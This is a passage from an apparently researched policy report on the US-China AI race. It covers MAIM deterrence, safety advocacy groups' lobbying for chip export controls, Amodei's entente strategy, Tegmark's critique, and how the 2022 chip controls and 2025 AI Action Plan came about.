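Mazarr's approach to data centers is close to the opposite of MAIM's. He would hide, disperse, defend and harden them, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would keep them visible and exposed. Frelinger and Mueller agree with Mazarr on resilience in their "rideout" strategy, also from RAND. China might reasonably find either approach alarming, since a hardened American data center could be a precaution or preparation for a sprint to superintelligence that nobody can interrupt.

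Mazarr's argument is more convincing if progress stays gradual, and following it would spare both countries from planning attacks on each other. It is weakest if AI starts improving itself rapidly, the case Hendrycks and Khoja care about most. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden change might be tempted to attack, but he thinks neither side currently expects one. If he is wrong, resilience would still be useful, but a promise not to attack would be much less useful.

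In August 2026 Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS brought the idea of striking data centers to a wider public. He pictured the United States as the attacker. MAIM applies to both the United States and China, and the 2025 paper used it mainly to explain why an American project would be unwise.

The two governments' talks, due by November, would be a natural place to discuss which projects each would find intolerable, whatever they think of MAIM.

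### Does MAIM temper the race or arm it?

"Superintelligence Strategy" warns American officials that trying to reach superintelligence first would make the country less safe, and it treats loss of control as a danger to both the winner and the loser of the race. An official who accepted this argument would have to reject the USCC's request. Fortune (2025) presented the paper as a warning against "reckless acceleration" from people who are not hostile to the AI industry.

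But the paper bases this advice on its insistence that superintelligence would be decisive, the third premise of the race framing. It compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. RAND researchers wanted officials to worry less about coming second, whereas MAIM depends on officials worrying so much that they would attack a nuclear power to avoid it. Delaney's advice to MAIM's supporters includes making China more concerned about the risks of a race to superintelligence. This carries an obvious attention hazard, because Chinese leaders who became convinced might prepare to sabotage American projects or start a project of their own.

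On balance, the proposal weakens the case for racing but makes the remaining rivalry more military. One half of it is easier to adopt than the other. Cyber commands can prepare attacks on foreign data centers without anyone's agreement. Inspections and agreed red lines need China's cooperation, and Congress would have to consent to leaving American laboratories exposed to attack. If Washington adopts only the easier half, it will have a new list of targets and as much reason to hurry as before. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promoted the paper to policymakers, described it as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership".

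## Safety advocacy groups and the China argument

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. By September 2025 its lobbying affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was asking Congress to keep American chips out of China so that the United States would stay ahead in AI. Other groups that worry about AI catastrophes made similar arguments.

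Their strategy has three premises: that officials act when the subject is China; that chip controls, laboratory security and testing make a catastrophe less likely whichever country leads; and that this benefit outweighs any harm from the extra hurry that talk of competition causes. Someone could accept all three without believing that China is racing to AGI.

### Tracking chips

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says its purpose is to promote policies that keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it from AI-related threats. On March 6, 2025, its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* called the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang "a call to action". Twelve days later, the fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* urged the government to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology".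 This fits awkwardly with the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund backed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would make it harder to smuggle advanced AI chips. The fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* has a section headed "AI Chips Decide the AI Race". It says that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%, and that the American lead grows because more computing lets companies use AI more widely. The section argues for a lasting economic advantage, without describing a point at which either country wins or mentioning loss of control of AI.

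The fund's claim that Huawei could produce only 200,000 AI chips a year looks doubtful. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman in Townhall, says Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of those may have come from stockpiles, and Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but the fund probably made China look more dependent on American chips than it was.

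According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would first require exporters to verify the location of their chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study stronger measures, such as protection against tampering, and could require them within two years.

The fund favors locating chips by measuring how long a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometers away. A chip that close to a server in Singapore can't be in China. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, but somebody who has copied its key could make it seem nearer. The method also can't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese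 company might be renting it over the internet.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Congress that location checks would let Washington approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between blocking sales and risking smuggling. That gave people who wanted to sell American chips abroad a reason to support the bill. In its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, the fund asks for much more, including chips that stop working in unauthorized countries. But when it endorsed the bill in March 2026, it promised that location checks needed no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". The milder version is easier to pass, but it would be less useful if governments wanted to enforce a halt to dangerous AI development.

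The fund's allies included Republicans who focus on China and Democrats such as Ted Lieu, who has long been interested in AI safety. The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, announced in *UNANIMOUS* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0.

### American buyers first

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for AI safety laws. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who also held senior posts at the Pentagon. In July 2025, ARI organized a letter from twenty national security experts and former officials opposing the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) described AI as "increasingly seen as decisive in 21st-century global leadership". This comes close to the race framing's claim that the leader wins, though the letter attributes the belief to others. The administration did not reverse its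 decision to allow the sales.

ARI then took up Senator Jim Banks's Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which would give American buyers of advanced chips priority over buyers in China and other "countries of concern". In a September letter, Carson and Oren Cass, founder of the conservative group American Compass, asked the Senate to keep the act in the annual defense bill. They argued that chips for China used the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for American companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

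Nvidia denied that there was a shortage, but Carson and Cass quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that "everything's sold out". They added that if Nvidia was right about supply, the bill would cost the company nothing, since it could satisfy American customers and still sell to China.

Nvidia later said Huang had been talking about renting computing in the cloud, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* answers Carson and Cass better, arguing that Chinese buyers will offer less or go elsewhere if they know an American company can take over the deal at the last minute, even if none ever does. So the bill could reduce Nvidia's sales even without a shortage, which is a drawback only if one wants Nvidia to sell to China.

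Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the GAIN AI Act to Transformer as "America First, for AI". *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, written by Chris MacKenzie for ARI, listed the bill's supporters that October, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and David Feith. The large AI companies, which stood to get more chips, issued no formal statements on the bill. MacKenzie told Transformer that they feared Nvidia would "move you to the back of the line". He had an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible because Nvidia supplies most of the chips.

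The Senate passed the bill that month as part of its defense package. David Sacks had urged Republicans to drop it, and the final defense law left it out.

In 2026 Congress took up three other chip bills, including a new one from Banks.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first choice of advanced chips | Removed from the defense bill in 2025 |
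| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese access to such chips in foreign data centers | Cleared for the final defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and extend American controls abroad after a period of talks | Cleared for the final defense bill |

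Congress still had to pass the defense bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

Safety groups were only part of the campaign. In June, FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of a hawkish Washington think tank, published a coalition letter warning that smuggling and other leaks would make the race "far harder to win". In November, a scandal over Huang's ties to the head of a Singapore company suspected of smuggling gave the sponsors a new reason to demand action, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

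That month ARI organized a letter from 15 experts asking the Justice Department to investigate what Nvidia knew about smuggling. The department would not comment on whether it was investigating. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) notes that the letter used the Trump administration's term "SI" (super intelligence) where most people would write AI. Lobbyists ordinarily adopt an administration's vocabulary, but calling existing chips "SI chip technology" blurs the distinction between current AI and superintelligence, which matters a great deal to people who fear superintelligence.

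### Watching China, and working with it

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made its China argument mainly in advice to the executive branch. In a submission on the AI Action Plan, IAPS (2025) told the administration that American leadership in AI was "under threat", partly because earlier export controls had been too weak. The plan, published that July, called for exploring location checks on chips and for monitoring advanced AI projects abroad. IAPS researchers welcomed both, and noted that DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers even though some public sources had discussed its importance months earlier.

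Others also asked for these measures, so their appearance in the plan is weak evidence of IAPS's influence. But monitoring would address Michael Kuiken's fear of a Chinese surprise at a much lower cost than a Manhattan Project, and it might also show officials that China is further behind than they think.

Encode, an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, has put more effort into state laws. It and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Encode's Adam Billen told TechCrunch in October 2025 that he wanted the United States to beat China, but that anyone who shared that goal should push for export controls and leave state safety laws alone. Encode used the China argument mostly to defend the state laws it supported. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it had also called for "true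 cooperation" between countries on governing AI.

### Amodei's "entente"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the China argument more fully than anyone else at a company that presents itself as focused on safety. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposes an "entente strategy", which he credits to a draft RAND paper.

In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would first gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by protecting its supply chain, building larger models quickly and denying its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would find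 it better to stop competing and accept the offer too. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position after the Soviet Union fell.

Amodei's plan offers rivals a reason to cooperate, which SCSP's promise of dominance did not. But its first step is the hardest for them to accept, because Chinese leaders would have to watch a hostile coalition gain military superiority and trust it to be generous afterwards. The plan also includes "scaling quickly", so Amodei can't treat the added speed as an unwanted side effect.

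The plan also sets aside no time for working out how to control powerful AI. Amodei had written elsewhere about the danger of losing control, and he meant this essay to describe what could go well, but a coalition that built powerful AI first and could not control it would have no benefits to share.

Anthropic has carried parts of this thinking into policy. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* supported strong chip controls and opposed blocking state AI laws. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The title of his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), is one any China hawk could have used. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favor chip controls, but they arguably conflict on state laws, which would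 bind Anthropic too.

### Does Washington act on China?

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. Committee votes on chips support her claim. Besides the unanimous vote on the Chip Security Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from David Sacks of the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

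The China argument did not save the GAIN AI Act or stop the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips. Both sides in those disputes said they wanted to beat China, and David Sacks thought the way to do it was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. When everyone claims to be helping the United States win, officials have to choose between them for other reasons, and Nvidia had better access to the president than any safety group.

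ARI won its biggest victories in a fight where its opponents used the China argument. In 2025 the technology industry and its allies tried to stop states from regulating AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* reports that one lobbyist warned "a fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America in its race with China. Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

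Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) talked about children, artists and workers instead. ARI's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* says the group helped to organize over 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators in the first fight over preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on those laws, and Congress left a second attempt out of that year's defense bill. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* reported that no federal statute had yet overridden state AI laws.

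So the first premise is only partly true. Talking about China helps get chip bills through committees, but it can fail against a determined company that has the president's support, and groups can win votes in Congress by large margins without it.

### What the policies do for safety

The three policies in the second premise reduce different risks. Good laboratory security keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists and foreign governments, whichever country built it. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous before its developer releases it. Chip controls slow Chinese developers but don't directly make American laboratories more careful.

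Chip controls could still reduce the total risk by leaving fewer companies able to build the most powerful systems. How much that helps depends on where the danger is greatest. Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one has a 5% chance. If chip controls cut the Chinese figure to 3%, the total risk falls by about two percentage points. But if the politics of competition also make the American laboratory hurry, and its risk rises to 12%, that increase cancels the reduction. A proportionally small increase in the leader's risk can cancel a proportionally large reduction in the follower's.

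Chip controls also leave other routes open. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude some 16 million queries, whose answers they could use to train their own models. RTVI's Russian-language report *Эксперты призвали США запретить экспорт ИИ-чипов в Китай* says that in April ARI cited such copying as a reason to ban chip exports, since the copiers also need computing power. They do, but a company can address the copying more directly by tightening access to its own model.

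The China argument supports testing less than any other policy, because testing takes time. An official who backs chip controls to beat China need not support testing, and may see it as a handicap. The sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill, wanted developers of the largest models to test them for severe dangers. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the China argument against the bill, telling Californians that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

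Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, so the China argument may not have decided the veto. But that argument put the bill's sponsors in a difficult position, because a group that tells Congress the United States must stay ahead of China will find it harder to tell a governor that a few months' delay doesn't matter.

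Safety groups can reply that industry would have used the argument anyway. In 2018, long before any of them lobbied on chips, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of the chip bills have since made the same argument. The former congressman writing in Townhall says the bills would weaken the companies "we need to win the AI race against China". He voted in 1998 to restrict satellite exports and saw foreign manufacturers respond by selling satellites with no American parts.

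### The attention hazard

People who worry about the attention hazard think safety groups could do harm even if they win every vote. An advocate can't explain why AI is dangerous without explaining how powerful it may become, and an official may remember the power but forget the warning about control, because acting on that warning brings no advantage over a rival.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to use AI much more widely, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment was once a concern of a few specialists, but Hegseth had heard of it and still chose speed. Nothing suggests that a safety group caused the order, but it shows that knowing about a danger isn't enough to make an official cautious.

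Critics within the movement often cite the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American program. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project went on, and in 1945 Szilard failed to persuade the government not to use the bomb on Japanese cities. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, used the story in a 2022 essay to warn people in AI against assuming they were in a race.

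The comparison with Szilard works well for what happened after his warning, since he soon had no say. It is less fair about his decision to warn. Szilard had strong grounds for fear, because German scientists had discovered fission and Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovakia. The evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI is much weaker.

The usual reply is that officials already saw AI as a competition with China. NSCAI warned about Chinese AI in 2021, the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI in 2024, all before the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called on policymakers to adopt "Superintelligence Strategy".

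This reply defends the groups' recent lobbying well, but it is a weaker defense of the movement as a whole. Jason Matheny, whom Transformer names among the people behind the 2022 controls, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Some of what officials "already" believed about AGI came from people who shared the groups' concerns. The reply also reduces the credit the groups can claim, because if Congress was going to restrict chips anyway, they mostly contributed details such as location checks.

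Safety groups have also asked for speed themselves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announced the fund's support for a Senate-led project to make American science ten times faster by 2030, partly through investment in AI and computing. Faster work on vaccines would be welcome, and the fund asked for "responsible" investment, but its lobbying still added to the extra demand for speed that is the concern of the third premise.

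A second reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a lead provides time to fix a dangerous model. But as with the Institute for Progress's plans, American companies would still be racing one another, and somebody would have to make them all stop.

Writing in *AI* in December, Parekh (2026) described Amodei's proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors. Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself. A law could bind all the American companies at once, which a lead over China can't do. It would also test whether officials who supported chip controls to gain time are willing to use any of that time. They may object that China will not wait, as opponents of SB 1047 did.

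### Advocates who refuse the race

Some safety advocates reject the strategy altogether. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organized the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, responded to Amodei's "entente" essay within days. In "The Hopium Wars", he called the contest to build AGI a suicide race, arguing that nobody knows how to control such a system, so it doesn't matter who builds it first.

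Tegmark proposed that the United States and China each protect themselves by imposing binding safety standards on their own companies, much as governments regulate medicines without waiting for a treaty. Both could then press other countries to follow. They could keep developing what he calls tool AI, systems that do useful work and stay under human control. A Chinese government that values its own power should be as unwilling as Washington to lose it to AI.

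The argument is strongest if racing is likely to produce uncontrollable AGI. If a careful leader could control AGI, it matters which country builds it first, and a government that restrained its companies while the other did not would be taking a real risk. Tegmark's plan is less suited to that case, although he would let both countries compete freely in tool AI.

In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. ControlAI, another campaign group, wants to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, but when it answered the administration's request for advice on the AI Action Plan, it stressed that the United States could safely build many other kinds of AI (ControlAI, 2025). This argument allows an official who wants American companies to succeed to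 oppose superintelligence without having to say that China is a threat.

The July 2026 employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for international tools to slow AI development. Its signers did not have to show that China had no interest in AGI, because a way to slow down together is more useful if both countries are competing than if neither is. By September the idea had reached the Democratic mainstream. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss it, along with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

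These groups have won less in Congress than the supporters of chip controls have. The laboratories ignored the 2023 call for a pause, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing is much harder to get than an amendment to a defense bill. But the two camps may need some of the same technology. Any agreement on the pace of AI development would require each government to know roughly where the other's advanced chips were and how it was using them. The Chip Security Act would help Washington locate American chips abroad. Beijing would also have to allow checks on Huawei's chips in China, and a law written to keep China behind gives Beijing little reason to agree.

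## What reached the White House, the Pentagon and Congress

The October 2022 chip controls are the clearest case of these organizations changing American policy. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence helped design the controls from inside the White House. The request for a Manhattan Project for AGI achieved much less. There is no public sign that Congress has funded one, and the closest measure it has passed sets up a Pentagon committee to study AGI.

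### Four tests of influence

Four kinds of evidence can connect a think tank's proposal to a government decision: shared wording, timing, people who moved into office, and officials' accounts of where an idea came from.

Shared wording is strong evidence of influence when the words are unusual, such as an odd deadline or a precise threshold, but weak evidence when they are common. For example, SCSP promised Trump "domination" in January 2025 and his AI Action Plan aimed at "global dominance" that July, but Trump had been talking about "energy dominance" since his first term. Timing is better at ruling out influence than at showing it, because a proposal made after a decision can't have caused it, while one made before may have been one of dozens.

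People who take office can bring ideas with them, but presidents tend to hire people who already share their views. An official who names a source gives the most direct evidence of influence, though officials may flatter their friends or misremember. A group's own claim of success is weaker evidence than either, since groups want to show donors that they succeed.

### The October 2022 chip controls

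On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described that month. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the administration also restricted the software and machinery for making such chips, and the components China would need to build that machinery itself, so a Chinese company that got around one restriction would run into the next.

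Chivvis (2026), a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy, describes in detail who designed the controls. Since Trump's first term, CSET had been working on ways to keep chips and chipmaking tools from China's military. When Biden took office, CSET's director, Jason Matheny, became a deputy assistant to the president, working at both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology. Chris McGuire, NSCAI's former director of research, joined the NSC's technology team. He and Chhabra led the work on where Washington could cut off the supply of chips and which laws would allow it.

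Transformer, citing WIRED, also names Ben Buchanan among the CSET people behind the controls. Chivvis does not mention him in this part of the history, so his role is less certain than the others'.

The NSC team assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, and that a small early restriction would therefore have a large effect later. By the summer of 2021 they had put their approach into an internal strategy paper, and the cabinet-level Principals Committee approved it. A plan for the first controls was ready by the end of that year. Matheny left for RAND three months before the administration announced the controls, but the strategy dates from his time in the White House.

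The delay came from an argument inside the government. Treasury officials, including Secretary Janet Yellen, thought China would catch up anyway and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. Research by CSET and NSCAI had suggested that China would struggle to replace the foreign equipment, because it lacked the expertise and because the equipment itself relied on American technology. Biden sided with the NSC. One official told Chivvis that China's angry reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 "enabled us to pull the trigger".

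The controls pass three of the four tests quite well: the people moved, the research came first, and officials described the connection themselves. The wording only partly matches. NSCAI had asked for controls on chipmaking equipment and a lead of at least two generations. The administration adopted the first but replaced the second with the largest lead it could get, because it expected that enough older chips, used together, could train a model as well as the newest ones.

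Washington might well have restricted chips without these people. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from advanced chipmakers, and the Pentagon was worried that China's armed forces were catching up. CSET's former staff probably made the controls broader and aimed them at the computing power used for AI. An official concerned only with missiles would have had less reason to do so.

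#### Was AGI the reason?

Biden officials told Chivvis that restrictions on technology would be essential for winning the race to AGI. But seven months after the announcement of the controls, The Japan Times (2023) reported that officials at the Pentagon and the NSC saw them partly as arms control, a way to slow China's work on AI weapons while governments agreed on rules for such weapons.

One official could easily have wanted both. But Chivvis's history came out in 2026, when AGI had become an ordinary subject in Washington, so officials may remember thinking about it in 2022 more than they actually did. The Japan Times report, which is closer to the event, describes a policy that someone could support without believing that AGI was near or that reaching it first would be decisive.

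#### What followed

A year later the Commerce Department extended the controls to many more chips, including some made for gaming. In 2023 Biden also ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and the Treasury issued the final rules in October 2024. By December 2024 his team was preparing to cap chip sales to countries around the world, especially those in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). A former official compared the aim to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". The Trump administration dropped the worldwide limits in May 2025.

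Congress paid for American chip factories. Schmidt and Work of NSCAI had estimated that reviving them would cost perhaps $35 billion, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion. Congress had authorized the program before NSCAI's final report came out, so the commission can't take much of the credit. Competition with China helped win some Republican votes, but a senior White House official told Chivvis that, apart from this law, the China argument "didn't tend to move people that much".

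### AGI in the Biden White House

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he had started planning for the possible arrival of AGI. That is earlier than in most accounts, which usually date the administration's concern with AGI to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes meetings in the White House Situation Room with people from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, the science office and the intelligence agencies. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, and simulated the two countries' moves against each other to see how a race might go.

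The details are classified, so the account depends on Sullivan's memory. His account makes the officials' story about AGI and the chip controls more believable, but he did not credit the exercise to any think tank. He said he came to take the possibility of catastrophic misalignment "extremely seriously". He wanted to win the race and saw no conflict between that and safety, because winning would be pointless if AI then worked against people.

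Biden's team also acted on one of NSCAI's more cautious ideas from 2021, a shared commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that AI would never control the decision to launch them. The agreement matches the recommendation unusually closely, but this doesn't prove that NSCAI was responsible, since the idea had many supporters and the agreement came more than three years later.

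### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered a new AI policy three days after his inauguration, and the White House published it as *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the plan. The introduction on the plan's White House website begins with "a race to achieve global dominance".

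According to the plan, as quoted by Asia Times, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. On these terms, the country whose technology is most widely used wins the race, even if it never builds AGI. TIME noted that the plan did not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of superhuman systems.

The omission fits what the president's advisers believed. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan thought talk of imminent AGI was harmful and that events had more or less refuted it. Models have since improved so much that it is hard to call the idea refuted. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan before leaving for the Foundation for American Innovation, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. One of the plan's three pillars is about getting other countries to adopt American technology,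 which is how Sacks defined victory.

The full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, is also mostly about adoption at home. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio saw slow adoption by large organizations as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how widely American and rival security services used AI.

Some of the think tanks' concerns still appear in America's AI Action Plan. The plan called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a program on understanding and controlling AI systems, because unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake. NSCAI had similarly argued in 2021 that commanders would not trust such models. The plan also supported a public program to give academics more computing power and data, similar to what NSCAI and researchers at Stanford had recommended. That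 proposal, which has very little to do with racing China to AGI, kept its support through a change of president and party.

### Company lobbying and DeepSeek

The plan does not mention AGI, so the USCC's recommendation and SCSP's memo probably did not shape it much. The influence of technology companies better explains much of what it contains. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as permission for industry to move as fast as it liked in the name of global competition. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from companies and trade groups, including the Business Roundtable and the chip designer Arm. That praise does not show that companies helped shape the plan, but other evidence connects them to it.

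Several of the officials came from the industry. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Jacob Helberg is harder to classify because he had ties to both the industry and the USCC. His move from the commission to a senior post at the State Department suggests it had influence, but he was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

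OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for the Action Plan and tied every request to it, from faster data-center construction to looser copyright rules for training data. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America "must win the AI war". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favored the industry.

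Defense contracts gave some companies another reason to talk about China. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both had pressed for a larger military AI budget, as NSCAI had. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still far below the $8 billion a year NSCAI had wanted for research alone.

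Lobbying is a poor explanation for the 2022 chip controls, because Nvidia fought them with what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign" and lost. Nvidia did much better in 2025. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the company's lobbyists had struggled in Washington until its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began dealing directly with Trump. Phenomenal World (2025) credits Huang's personal lobbying with persuading the president to let Nvidia sell to China again.

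Huang argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips, as the Treasury had inside the Biden administration. Trump accepted the argument after it had failed to persuade Biden. That is a reason to be cautious about explaining policy by the quality of a think tank's research, including the research behind the 2022 controls.

The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the release can't have been the reason for the repeal, although it is the other common explanation. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and the day R1 came out. Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to do so.

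DeepSeek made officials more anxious about China, and lobbyists quickly used that anxiety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that it should cut regulation. Randall Schriver of the USCC told Axios that the news was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls. Since the same model could be used to argue for both deregulation and tighter export controls, it probably explains why officials felt rushed better than it explains which policies they chose.

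Much of this evidence about companies comes from an article in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND. Blaming technology companies for the race could suit that funder. But the article also names CSET, RAND and Coefficient Giving among those that seem to have shaped Biden's policy, and readers can easily check where officials used to work.

### A Manhattan Project for science

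On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A year earlier the USCC had used the same comparison to ask for a program to build AGI, which is not the purpose of Trump's order (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025).

| | USCC's request, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
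| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Race to and acquire AGI | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Leadership | Left to the executive branch | The secretary of energy |
| Means | Multiyear contracts with leading companies, and priority for their supplies | Federal supercomputers, laboratories and data, with private partners |
| Money | No sum | No sum; depends on what Congress provides |
| First result | No date | A platform working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days |

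The platform would train AI models on the government's scientific data and create agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Its subjects include fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and chips. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. Trump's order also begins with a race for "global technology dominance" but never mentions AGI, so the White House took up the comparison with the Manhattan Project without the proposal that had made the comparison famous in AI policy.

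A secret AGI project remains possible, though a large one would be as hard to hide in the United States as in China. The government also has less need to fund such a project than it had to fund the Manhattan Project in 1942, because private companies are already spending heavily. TIME estimated in August 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were together spending the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year on data centers. An official who wanted the United States to reach AGI first could leave the cost to these companies, and one who doubted that AGI was near would see no reason to fund a project.

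### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

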